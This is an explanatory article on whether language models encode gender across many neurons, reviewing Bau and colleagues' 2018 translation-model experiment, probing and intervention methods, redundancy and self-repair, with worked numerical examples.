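# Is gender distributed across a language model's neurons, and does that make it hard to control?

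## What does it mean for a model to encode gender, and for the encoding to be distributed?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next, missing or translated word. The network represents every word as a list of numbers. Some of those numbers must depend on gender, since a model that writes correct Spanish puts *la* before some nouns and *el* before others, and a model that writes correct English usually refers back to *my sister* as *she*. A model encodes gender if the numbers for masculine words differ consistently from those for feminine words. The encoding is localised if one or a few numbers account for the difference, and distributed if many numbers each contribute a small part of it.

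The distinction matters to anyone who wants to correct a model by changing those numbers directly, e.g. to stop a translation system from translating every doctor as a man. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They had less success with gender than with tense or grammatical number, and conjectured that number and gender are more distributed than tense. Three claims are easy to confuse: that gender is spread over many numbers, that nobody can change it through a few of them, and that nobody can change it without changing other things too. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

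### Neurons and activations

A model splits text into words or pieces of words and looks up a stored vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each piece. Each layer then replaces these vectors with new ones. Most layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so *bank* starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan" but ends up with a different one in each.

Here, a neuron is one coordinate of such a vector, and its activation is its value for a given word in a given text. If **h** is the vector for a word, h₁ is the activation of neuron 1, h₂ is the activation of neuron 2, and so on.

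The architecture determines which vector a neuron belongs to. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for translation until about 2017, processes a sentence one word at a time. After each word, it updates an internal memory and outputs a vector called the hidden state, which depends on the current word and on what remains in memory from other words. A neuron in an LSTM is one unit of the hidden state. The LSTMs that Bau and colleagues trained had 500 such units per layer.

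Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward block, which works on each word's vector separately. Some researchers use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the layer's output vector, while others use it to mean a hidden unit of the feed-forward block. In its simplest form, the feed-forward block computes W₂ f(W₁**x**). It multiplies the incoming vector **x** by a matrix W₁ to get a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function f to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. The hidden units are the entries of the longer list after f is applied. Each one adds its own fixed vector (a column of W₂) to the block's output, in proportion to its activation.

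A translation model usually has two parts. The encoder turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, one for each word. The decoder produces the translation word by word, and at each step it uses the words it has already produced and a weighted mixture of the encoder's vectors. Changing an encoder neuron therefore changes the vectors the decoder uses without changing the source sentence.

### Grammatical, factual and stereotypical gender

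For linguists, gender is mainly a way of sorting nouns. Kibort and Corbett, in *Gender*, adopt Charles Hockett's definition of genders as classes of nouns "reflected in the behavior of associated words". In *Number of Genders*, Corbett says a language has gender only if it has agreement, meaning that words outside the noun change their form according to the type of noun. Spanish has this kind of gender, called grammatical gender. *Mesa* (table) requires the article *la* and the adjective *roja* (red), while a masculine noun such as *libro* (book) requires *el* and *rojo*. *Mesa* is feminine even though there is nothing female about a table.

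English has no such system, but some of its nouns include gender in their meaning. *Sister* means a female sibling, so a model that continues with *she* has used the word correctly. Veloso and Schütze (2026) call this factual gender in *GKnow*, a set of test sentences about gender in English. They call a guess based on social association stereotypical gender, and give *nurse* as an example. *Nurse* doesn't specify the person's gender, so a model that completes "The nurse is nice, isn't" with *she* has followed a pattern in its training text. McConnell-Ginet, in *Gender and its relation to sex*, distinguishes more broadly between gender as a classification of nouns and gender as the social, cultural and psychological phenomena attached to sex.

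A finding about one kind of gender may not hold for another, because a model learns them from different evidence and needs them for different tasks. Articles and adjectives in Spanish text consistently mark *mesa* as feminine, and the model needs that information to produce further articles and adjectives. The evidence for *nurse* is only that it appears more often with words like *she*, and a single *his* later in the sentence can override that association. A neuron that raises the probability of *she* after *nurse* may have no effect on the articles and adjectives the model produces for *mesa*.

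The categories can also overlap. Spanish *hermana* (sister) is feminine in both grammar and meaning. Even nouns for things can pick up social associations. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) give the examples of *luna* (moon, feminine), which literature often links with softness, and *sol* (sun, masculine), which it links with strength. Veloso and Schütze found that two English-language transformers use largely the same components for factual and stereotypical gender. They could not test whether grammatical gender shares those components, because their test sentences were in English, which has no grammatical gender.

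### How gender differs from tense and number

eCampusOntario's *Morphology*, an open textbook, describes tense as the contrast between present and past (or future and non-future), typically marked on the verb. Most verbs can appear in any tense. *Supported* becomes *supports*, and the rest of the sentence can usually stay as it is. Number is nearly as free, since most nouns for things one can count have a singular and a plural, as in *mesa* and *mesas*.

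Gender works differently, because most nouns have a fixed gender. *Mesa* has no masculine form, so using a masculine noun in that position means picking another word, such as *escritorio* (desk), and then changing the article *la* to *el* and the adjective *roja* to *rojo*. The main exceptions are nouns for people, such as *profesor* and *profesora*, or *actor* and *actriz*.

This makes gender harder to study as well as harder to change. To study how a model encodes tense, a researcher can compare the same verb in two tenses, and most of the difference between the activations will be due to tense. The activations for *mesa* and *libro* also differ because one word means "table" and the other "book". Xiao and Li therefore average over many nouns, about 3,000 of each gender in Spanish and as many in French, and place them all in the same ten or so neutral sentence templates. Differences in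 meaning then largely cancel out, although any that correlate with gender across the vocabulary will remain.

### Localised and distributed encodings

Take a layer with four neurons and suppose that masculine and feminine nouns have the following average activations.

| Encoding and gender | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised, feminine | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Localised, masculine | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
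| Distributed, feminine | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Distributed, masculine | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In both layers, the masculine and feminine averages are 4 apart. Individual nouns scatter around these averages because neurons also respond to things other than gender. Suppose the scatter is normal and independent for each neuron, with a standard deviation of 2, and half of the nouns are feminine. In the localised layer, guessing "feminine" whenever neuron 3 is above zero is right 84% of the time, and the other neurons don't help. In the distributed layer, any single neuron gives 69% accuracy, and reaching 84% requires all four.

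Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons and fall somewhere between these extremes. Even a small share of a model's neurons can number in the thousands. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) reports that gender-specific neurons typically make up less than 0.5% of the total, with most of them in early layers. Llama-3.1-8b, a mid-sized transformer, has roughly 459,000 feed-forward hidden units, and 0.5% of those is about 2,300.

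*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defined a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, drawing on the philosopher Tim van Gelder, notes that one common usage requires only the first condition, that many units represent each item. If many neurons encode gender, someone editing the model may have to change many of them, and if each of those neurons also encodes other properties, the edit is likely to disturb those too.

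Whether an encoding is distributed also depends on what it encodes. Hinton and colleagues thought of single units as representing small features of an item, and of the item as the combination of those features. A neuron that was active for all feminine nouns and no others would fit their scheme. It would be one element in a distributed representation of the word *mesa*, and also a localised encoding of gender.

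They tested what happens when such a network loses a unit. Their simulation linked 20 three-letter words to 20 randomly chosen meanings through 20 intermediate units, enough for each word to have its own. Training still produced a shared code in which every unit was used for many words. The trained network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were the exact meaning of another word.

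Hinton and colleagues also explained why sharing units can make a code more accurate. Suppose n units encode a feature with k continuous dimensions, such as the position and orientation of an edge. If each unit covers its own small zone of the possibilities, accuracy grows only with the k-th root of n. If the zones are larger and overlap, accuracy grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1), where r is the radius of a zone, so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. This gain depends on few features being present at once. The argument gives no strong reason to expect gender in particular to be distributed, since Spanish gender has two values and one neuron could hold it. A better reason would be superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using slightly overlapping directions.

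### The choice of axes

In the distributed layer above, the weighted sum ½(h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄) averages 2 for feminine nouns and −2 for masculine ones, as neuron 3 does in the localised layer. Such a sum defines a direction in the space of activations. Here the direction is **u** = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), and the sum is the inner product **u**·**h**. If we redrew the axes so that **u** was one of them, gender would lie on a single coordinate, although the layer would not have changed. A property can therefore involve every neuron and still lie along one direction.

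Xiao and Li look for this sort of direction. Their simplest method subtracts the average vector of one gender from that of the other, and they compare it with two methods that search for the combination that best separates the classes. All three methods assume that a linear direction exists. None of them determines how many neurons matter, so one would have to judge that from the weights. A direction with one large weight and hundreds near zero is effectively localised.

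Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted that there is any reason to focus on individual neurons rather than directions in activation space. For image-recognition networks, they collected the images that most strongly activated a single neuron, then the images that scored highest along a randomly chosen direction. The two collections looked about equally coherent, e.g. handwritten digits with the same kind of stroke. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning and individual neurons have no special status. The evidence is somewhat thin because it rests on visual inspection of only the highest-scoring images.

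The architecture also gives a reason to treat some axes as special. The function f in a feed-forward block acts on each hidden unit separately, and an LSTM applies its non-linear functions in the same way, so rotating the axes before either step would change the computation. Rotating the output of a transformer layer matters less, because the next layers begin by multiplying that output by matrices that could largely absorb the rotation. So "how many neurons encode gender?" is a better-defined question for LSTM units and feed-forward hidden units than for coordinates of a transformer layer's output.

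### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two ways of finding where a model encodes a property. The first is to train a classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. To probe for gender, they run the model on words of known gender, record the activations of a whole layer or a single neuron, train the probe to predict gender from them, and test it on words it has not seen. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Suppose that in the distributed four-neuron layer, the next layer gave weight only to neuron 1. A probe would do equally well on any of the four neurons, even though the other three would not affect the model's behaviour.

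In an intervention, researchers change activations while the model runs and measure how the output changes. The crudest kind is ablation, which sets neurons to zero or to their average value. Researchers can also set a neuron to the value it normally has for the other gender, or intervene on a direction **u**. If **u** has length 1, replacing **h** with **h** − (**u**·**h**)**u** removes the component of **h** along **u** and leaves the rest unchanged. Bau and colleagues used a probe to pick out neurons, then an intervention to test them.

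Interventions can also mislead. Changing a neuron that carries gender may not affect the output, because other neurons may make up for its loss. The change may also push the model into a state that no ordinary text produces, shifting the output for reasons unrelated to gender. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often the intended change appears and the intervention's selectivity, the degree to which it changes the intended property and nothing else. For example, an edit that makes a model less likely to write *she* after *nurse* reduces a stereotype, but if it also makes the model less likely to write *she* after *sister*, it has made the model less accurate in using English pronouns.

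## Where does the claim come from?

The idea that gender is hard to control because it is distributed comes from one experiment on machine translation. Bau and colleagues at MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute posted the paper online in November 2018 and presented it in 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to know how much translation quality depends on individual neurons, whether those neurons encode recognisable linguistic properties, and whether changing them can steer the translation. Gender is only a small part of their results.

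### The translation models

They trained 18 models on a corpus of United Nations documents. Three models translated from English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three more reproduced their English input. Within each group of three, every model was trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences. Each model had an LSTM encoder and an LSTM decoder, both with two layers of 500 units. Each model built the starting vector for a word from its letters, so the encoder had access to endings such as *-ed* and *-s*.

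The neurons in this experiment are the LSTM units in the encoder's top layer. The encoder processes only English, which has no grammatical gender. If its neurons still activate differently for words with masculine and feminine Spanish translations, the likely reason is that this helps the decoder produce Spanish.

### Ranking neurons and erasing them

Neuron 12 in one model has no particular connection to neuron 12 in another. But if separately trained models all develop a neuron that rises and falls on the same words, whatever it encodes is probably useful for translation. Bau and colleagues could check this directly, since every encoder read English and they could run the same sentences through all of them. Their main score for neuron i of model m was

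MaxCorr(i, m) = max |ρ(xᵢᵐ, xⱼᵐ′)|,

where xᵢᵐ is the neuron's activation on each word, ρ is the Pearson correlation, and the maximum is over every neuron j in every other model m′. A neuron scores highly if it has a close match, or a close mirror image, in at least one other model.

They also tried three alternatives. The first, MinCorr, finds a neuron's best match in each of the other models and keeps the lowest of those correlations, which favours neurons that have a close match in every model. The second uses linear regression to predict a neuron from all 500 neurons of another model, so it can detect a property that is held in one neuron in one model but spread over many in another. The third, SVCCA, matches directions between models and ranks the directions instead of individual neurons.

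To test the rankings, they erased neurons and measured the damage in BLEU, a standard automatic score for translation quality. BLEU rewards a machine translation for sharing words and phrases with one or more human translations, called references. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) set out the calculation in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. For each n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of n-word sequences in the machine translation that also occur in the reference. A sequence earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so "the the the the" gets p₁ = ½ if the reference contains *the* twice. Then

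BLEU = BP × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼.

BP is a penalty for brevity. If r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the machine translation, BP equals 1 when c is at least r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. A translation that is a fifth shorter than the reference loses about 22% of its score. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but researchers usually multiply it by 100 and call the units points.

Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, set the chosen neurons to zero for every source word, and then ran the decoder. In an English-Spanish model, erasing the 50 top-ranked neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. This held for both correlation rankings and the regression ranking. Erasing SVCCA directions did more damage for the number removed, as erasing just the top five lowered BLEU by 15 points.

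So a tenth of the neurons accounted for a large share of the model's overall translation quality. But the neurons that matter most for quality need not be the ones that encode gender.

### What single neurons encoded

The activations of many of the top neurons depended on a word's position in the sentence. In one English-Spanish model, position accounted for 92% of the variance in the activation of neuron 464, which ranked first on MaxCorr. The regression and SVCCA rankings, which combine many neurons, more often picked out neurons or directions that depended on the current word. Bau and colleagues inferred that a word's identity is often distributed over several neurons because words carry several kinds of linguistic information, whereas position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent.

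They had more direct evidence for parentheses. They scored each neuron on how well it detected words inside brackets or quotation marks, using F1, a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found (1 is perfect). In the same English-Spanish model, the best neuron scored 0.66 and the next best 0.23. They took this gap to mean that the property is relatively localised.

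They also found a neuron for gender, neuron 269, which ranked 14th of 500 on MaxCorr. It was strongly positive for *islands*, *activities* and *measures*, whose usual Spanish translations are feminine, and strongly negative for *states*, *principles* and *aspects*, whose translations are masculine. Two of the top 20 SVCCA directions also appeared to track Spanish gender. But they published no F1 score for neuron 269 and didn't compare it with the next-best neuron, so we can't tell how much of the information about gender lay in other neurons.

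### The control protocol

The researchers wanted to control translations because of gender bias. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean *he* or *she*, but in September 2018 Google Translate translated it as *he* in a sentence about a doctor and *she* in one about a nurse. If a user knew the right gender from another source, changing a few neurons might make the system use that gender.

The experiment was about something slightly different, because it used masculine and feminine tags on Spanish words. The published examples involve nouns such as *parties* and *questions*, whose gender is purely grammatical. The protocol had five steps.

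1. Tag the English and Spanish words in a development set (text kept apart from the training data) for tense, number or gender, using the language-processing program spaCy.
2. Align the two texts, i.e. work out which Spanish word translates which English word, using an alignment model trained on two million UN sentences.
3. For each encoder neuron separately, use its activation on the English word to predict the property of the aligned Spanish word. The classifier was a Gaussian mixture model, which fits one normal curve to the activations for masculine words and another to those for feminine words, and then assigns a word to whichever curve makes its activation more likely.
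4. Take each word with the value to be changed, set the k most predictive neurons to a chosen number α on that word, and generate a new translation.
5. Tag and align the new translation, and count a success if the English word now aligns with a Spanish word that has the desired value.

Step 3 is the probe and step 4 is the intervention. The correlation rankings aren't used to choose which neurons to edit, so the erasure results don't show that the five neurons edited for gender mattered to the decoder.

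### A puzzling sign in the formula

Bau and colleagues defined the new activation as

α = µ₁ + β(µ₁ − µ₂),

where µ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the value they were changing from, µ₂ is its average for the value they were changing to, and β is a number they could adjust. With these definitions, a positive β moves the neuron the wrong way. Suppose a neuron averages −0.3 for masculine words and 0.3 for feminine ones, and the aim is to turn masculine into feminine. Then α = −0.3 − 0.6β. Setting β = 1 gives −0.9, which is further from the feminine average than the starting point. Reaching the feminine average takes β = −1, and going beyond it takes a larger negative number.

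The November 2018 version and the conference version give the same formula and definitions, although other numbers changed (the F1 of one tense neuron rose from 0.56 to 0.66). Either the experiments used negative values of β, or the descriptions of µ₁ and µ₂ were swapped. A swap seems more likely because it gives the formula a natural reading, in which β = 0 gives the average for the desired value and a positive β overshoots it.

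A later method by one of the same researchers also moves activations towards the new value. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, replaced the activations **h** of the chosen neurons with **h** + α(q(z′) − q(z)), where q(z) is the average for the old value, q(z′) is the average for the new one, and α is now a set of non-negative multipliers. This method shifts each word's original activations, whereas the 2018 method gives every edited word the same activation and so erases anything else the neuron encoded about that word.

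The sign probably makes no difference to the results. Two thirds of past-tense verbs changed to the present, and pushing a neuron away from the present tense would be unlikely to cause that.

### The results for tense, number and gender

Bau and colleagues reported these best success rates for an English-Spanish model.

| Property changed | Neurons modified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, past to present | 1 | 67% |
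| Tense, present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

For gender, modifying more than five neurons, or 1% of the layer, did not help.

When an edit to tense failed, it usually removed the original tense without producing the new one. Of 1,225 words whose translations were in the past tense, 820 (67%) aligned with a present-tense word after the edit, 311 aligned with no tensed word, 85 stayed in the past, and 9 aligned with words in both tenses. In the other direction, 1,586 of 3,235 words (49%) changed to the past, 1,363 (42%) lost their tense, and 256 (8%) stayed in the present. Editing one neuron was therefore enough to remove the original tense in more than 90% of cases. Bau and colleagues called the loss of tense a partial success.

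They published no such counts for gender. The 79% of attempts that failed may have left the gender unchanged or produced something with no gender to tag. The first outcome would suggest that the edit was too weak, and the second that it was strong enough to disrupt the word but did not make the decoder produce a suitable replacement.

The edit lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points at the best success rate for tense. Some loss is unavoidable if the reference translations kept the original tense, as they presumably did, because even a perfect edit then counts as an error. Changing one word in the middle of a sentence breaks one single-word match, two two-word matches, three three-word matches and four four-word matches. A change of gender would normally lower the score more than a change of tense, since more words change.

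### "The interested parties"

Bau and colleagues illustrate the number and gender edits with the same phrase. In each case they changed a single neuron, and only on the word *parties*.

| Neuron | α | Translation of "The interested parties" |
|---|---|---|
| Number | −1 | abiertas particulares |
| Number | −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas |
| Number | −0.25, −0.125 or 0 | Las partes interesadas |
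| Number | 0.125 | La parte interesada |
| Number | 0.25 | Cuestion interesada |
| Number | 0.5 or 1 | Gran útil |
| Gender | −0.5 or −0.25 | Los partidos interados |
| Gender | 0 or 0.25 | Las partes interesadas |

At α = 0.125, the number edit correctly changes *Las partes interesadas* to *La parte interesada*. The article and adjective turn singular along with the noun, although nobody edited the activations for *the* or *interested*. Bau and colleagues thought this was probably because the decoder is a strong language model of Spanish. Larger values of α produce nonsense that is still singular, such as *gran útil* (roughly "great useful").

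Gender is harder to edit because *parte* in this sense has no masculine form, so the decoder has to find another noun. It produced *partidos*, and the article became masculine to match. The edit changed the gender but also damaged the translation. Bau and colleagues described *parte* and *partido* as synonyms, but a *partido* is usually a political party or a sports match, while the parties to an agreement are *partes*. *Interados* is not a Spanish word (the correct form would be *interesados*).

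A second example worked better. Without the edit, the model translated "Questions relating to information" as *Cuestiones relativas a la información*. Setting the gender neuron to −1 on *questions* changed the translation to *Temas relativos a la información*, which uses a masculine noun meaning "topics" and a matching adjective. Bau and colleagues acknowledged cherry-picking their examples, but these two are enough to show that changing one neuron can sometimes change a noun's gender.

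The tense examples cover all five target languages, and some needed far more extreme values than the gender examples. Setting the tense neuron to 0 moved the Spanish translation of *supported* into the present, but the French translation needed −20. In Chinese, which does not usually mark tense, a value of −50 produced an expression for an action in progress. An LSTM computes each unit's activation as a number between 0 and 1 times a number between −1 and 1, so no sentence could produce a value of −20. The gender examples stayed within the normal range.

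### The conjecture

Bau and colleagues conjectured that the rates for number and gender were low because "these properties are more distributed than tense, which makes controlling them more difficult." This combines a claim about how the model encodes the properties with a claim about why the edits failed, and they tested neither. They did not count the neurons needed to predict each property, which would have helped them compare how widely the properties are spread. They also did not examine other reasons why gender might be hard to control, such as the need to find a different noun.

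Bau and colleagues already had some of the data needed to test the conjecture. In step 3 of the protocol, they scored every neuron on how well it predicted gender, so they could have compared the best neuron with the second-best, as they had for parentheses. Instead, they supported the conjecture with the pattern of success rates it was meant to explain. The finding that extra neurons did not help fits poorly with the conjecture. If gender is spread over many neurons, changing more of them should help eventually, unless the additional neurons were badly chosen or the edits interfered with each other. They suggested that future work could look for more sophisticated ways to control several neurons at once.

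Their single-neuron scores for number also fit the conjecture poorly. In the English-Spanish model that contained neuron 269, one neuron detected plural nouns with an F1 of 0.85, while the best neuron for tense scored 0.59. If one highly predictive neuron were enough for control, number should have been easier to change than tense. The comparison is rough, because these scores measure how well a neuron predicts properties of the English words, and the control experiment chose neurons that predicted properties of the Spanish ones. Still, it suggests that something besides localisation affected the success rates.

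The conjecture is also narrower than it may sound. It compares number and gender with tense in LSTM translation models trained on UN documents, and Bau and colleagues left transformers for future work. Overall, they concluded instead that "not all information is distributed" in translation models, and that individual neurons capture many grammatical properties.

Later accounts of the experiment emphasized different things. MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope* reported the success rates, 67% for tense and 21% for gender, as preliminary results and quoted Belinkov: "It's still a work in progress." Three of his co-authors, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), wrote in a survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, that the group had found neurons for gender and number agreement and manipulated them to control the output. They mentioned neither the success rates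 nor the conjecture, so someone who read only the survey could take the experiment as evidence that gender is easy to control.

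## Why would a distributed encoding resist changes to a few neurons?

Bau and colleagues did not explain why spreading a property over many neurons should make it harder to control. The simplest explanation is that each neuron contributes only a small share. If 500 neurons contribute equally to a total that determines whether a translation is masculine or feminine, changing five of them can't change the total much unless their activations change by a very large amount.

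### Moving five neurons out of 500

Let **h** be the vector of activations for a word, and suppose that the later layers depend on gender only through a weighted sum,

g = **w**·**h** = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …,

with the weights scaled so that **w** has length 1. Let D be the average of g for feminine words minus its average for masculine words. An edit that turns a typical masculine word into a typical feminine one has to raise g by D.

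In a layer of 500 neurons, the size that Bau and colleagues edited, equal weights would each be 1/√500, or about 0.045. If every neuron also differs equally between the genders, each neuron's feminine average is D/√500 above its masculine average, and each neuron contributes D/500 to the difference in g. Raising five neurons by D/√500 each then raises g by 5D/500, or 1% of D.

A researcher can also push the neurons past their feminine averages. To get all of D from five neurons, each has to move by 4.47D, which is 100 times its usual difference. The combined displacement has length √5 × 4.47D = 10D, compared with D for an edit along **w** that moves all 500 neurons by their usual difference. In general, getting D from k of d equally weighted neurons takes a displacement of length √(d/k) × D.

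Whether 4.47D is a large change depends on how much the neurons normally vary. Suppose each varies independently around its average, with a standard deviation of D/4. A cut-off halfway between the two averages of g then sorts 98% of words correctly, although any single neuron sorts only 54% correctly. In this layer, 4.47D is 18 standard deviations, and ordinary text would never move a neuron that far. If each neuron can move at most two standard deviations, overshooting still helps a good deal, but five neurons shift g by only 11% of D, and a full shift of D takes 45.

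### Side effects on other properties

Suppose grammatical number is another weighted sum over the same neurons, with a weight of +1/√500 on half of them and −1/√500 on the other half. Its direction is perpendicular to **w**. An edit along **w** moves all the neurons equally, so the positive and negative contributions cancel and the sum for number doesn't change.

The shifts from five neurons can't cancel in this way, because five is odd. Each neuron that moves by 4.47D shifts number by 0.2D, up or down. If the signs split three to two, number shifts by 0.2D in total. If they split four to one, it shifts by 0.6D, and if all five agree, it shifts by D, as much as gender does. A researcher who chose the five neurons without regard to number would get these outcomes 63%, 31% and 6% of the time.

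The displacement has length 10D, and its component along **w** has length D. The rest, of length √(10² − 1²)D ≈ 9.95D, lies in directions unrelated to gender, so it may change any property that later layers compute from those directions, not only grammatical number.

### Unequal weights

Someone who can choose which neurons to edit is worst off when all the weights are equal. Let p be the chosen neurons' share of the total squared weight, and suppose as before that each neuron's usual difference between the genders is proportional to its weight. Moving the chosen neurons by their usual difference then raises g by pD. The shortest displacement that raises g by D using only these neurons has length D/√p, and its component in directions unrelated to gender has length D√(1/p − 1).

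| Share of squared weight held by five neurons | Effect of moving them by their usual difference | Displacement needed for D | Part unrelated to gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (equal weights) | 0.01D | 10D | 9.95D |
| 10% | 0.1D | 3.2D | 3D |
| 50% | 0.5D | 1.4D | D |
| 90% | 0.9D | 1.05D | 0.33D |

If five of the 500 neurons hold half the squared weight in equal parts and the other 495 hold the rest, each of the five has to move by only twice its usual difference, or 2.5 standard deviations on the assumptions above. Gender would be distributed, in that hundreds of neurons carry some of it, but changing those five would be enough to control it. So whether a few neurons can control gender depends less on how many neurons are involved than on how unevenly they share the weight.

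A model can spread a property very unevenly across its neurons. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. They replaced the activations of one or two feed-forward hidden units with the values those units take for the opposite kind of statement. This lowered the models' margin in favour of the right verdict by 53 to 57%. A complete reversal would lower it by 200%, so one or two units out of several hundred thousand produced just over a quarter of the full change. The study tested true-or-false verdicts rather than gender, but it shows that a large model doesn't have to spread a two-valued property evenly.

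A researcher also has to find the neurons with large weights. If a neuron's usual difference is not proportional to its weight, the neurons that best predict gender may not be the ones that most affect later layers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found this sort of mismatch in image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10, where units that responded more selectively to one class tended to matter slightly less to performance (a correlation of −0.43). Bau and colleagues chose neurons by how well they predicted gender, so their five may have held less of the weight than the five neurons with the largest weights.

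### Activations outside the normal range

The weighted sum is an approximation, and it is least reliable for the extreme activations that an edit to a few neurons requires. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push activations away from those the network naturally produces. This is harmless if later computations ignore the directions involved, but it can also be misleading, because the edit may produce the intended output through what *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes as hidden pathways that the model doesn't normally use. A successful extreme edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited neurons normally carry gender.

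Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 feed-forward hidden units in a small transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, because setting them to zero reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 lowered that preference by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units did almost nothing. But giving the chosen units the values they took for other capital questions barely changed the preference. Their activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.5 and a typical variation of 0.1, so setting them to zero had moved them about 20 times as far as they usually varied. The preference depended on those activations staying near their usual level, but they held no detectable information about the particular question.

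Very small edits can fail for a different reason. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that trained transformers have regions of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output, separated by boundaries where small changes affect it a lot. If such a boundary separates masculine from feminine, moving an activation 1% of the way towards it may have no effect.

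Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether this damping depends on direction. They used layer outputs for pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" to derive a gender direction, and derived directions for other concepts in the same way. In six transformers, a push along one of these directions disturbed later layers more than an equal push along a mixture of two. The difference was small. Their fitted curve for gender and wealth implies that, if the model is equally sensitive to both, a push along an even mixture needs to be only about 6% larger to have the same effect as a push along either direction alone. An edit to five equally weighted neurons is mostly unrelated to gender, so it should have slightly less effect than the weighted sum predicts.

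### Redundant copies

So far, every neuron has contributed to a single total. A model could also store several copies of the gender information, each sufficient on its own. This is called redundancy, and it is different from distribution. If two neurons each carry all the gender information, the encoding is redundant but still localised.

The effect of editing one copy of the gender information depends on how later layers combine the copies. If they average two copies, editing one moves the result halfway, as in a weighted sum. If they use the second copy only when the first is missing, setting the first to zero has no effect, but giving it the value for the other gender may still switch the output to that gender. If they follow the majority of three copies, the output switches completely, but only once two have been edited.

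Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, estimated that 85% of the neurons in two early transformers, BERT and XLNet, were redundant. For any one task, they could remove at least 92%. These results show that much of the information in the removed neurons is also available in others, but not that the model would use the other copies if one changed.

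Some copies may have no effect until the main one is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup components in transformers by removing a primary set and measuring which other components became more important. It also showed mathematically that measuring one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. If gender had such backups, a ranking of single neurons would miss them.

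Redundancy can also make control easier. In a second experiment, Yavuz used riddles that require two facts, such as one whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. He gave 12 hidden units the activations they had for a simpler question whose answer is Simba, and the model usually changed its answer to match. Where this worked, either of two groups with no units in common could reverse the model's preference alone in 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. Someone editing these models has several small sets to choose from. Copies make control harder only if the unedited ones can outweigh or replace the edited one.

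### Later layers that compensate

Later layers may also undo part of an edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took a 7-billion-parameter transformer, replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output for a different prompt, and measured the score of the word that the intact model ranked first. When they did this to layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. A later attention layer often contributed more to the score than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top word's score, also lowered it less.

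If later layers cancel 70% of a change, an edit has to be 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 times as large to have the same effect. An edit along **w** would need the same increase, so compensation alone is no reason to expect distributed properties to be harder to control than localised ones.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and found that the rest of the model partly compensated, by an amount that differed greatly from one word to the next. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from normalisation, a step that divides a word's vector by its overall size. Removing a component usually makes the vector smaller, so dividing by its size enlarges whatever is left. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

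Ahmad and colleagues proposed one anyway. In their account, nothing switches on after the edit, because certain components already oppose the signal in the unedited model. If λ is the strength of the signal (1 for normal, 0 for removed, −1 for reversed), such a component contributes

E(λ) = a + γλ,

where a and γ are constants and γ is negative. When the signal weakens, the opposition weakens in proportion, which looks like repair. Of 81 downstream components that they tested, 52 behaved in this way and 16 reinforced the signal instead. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

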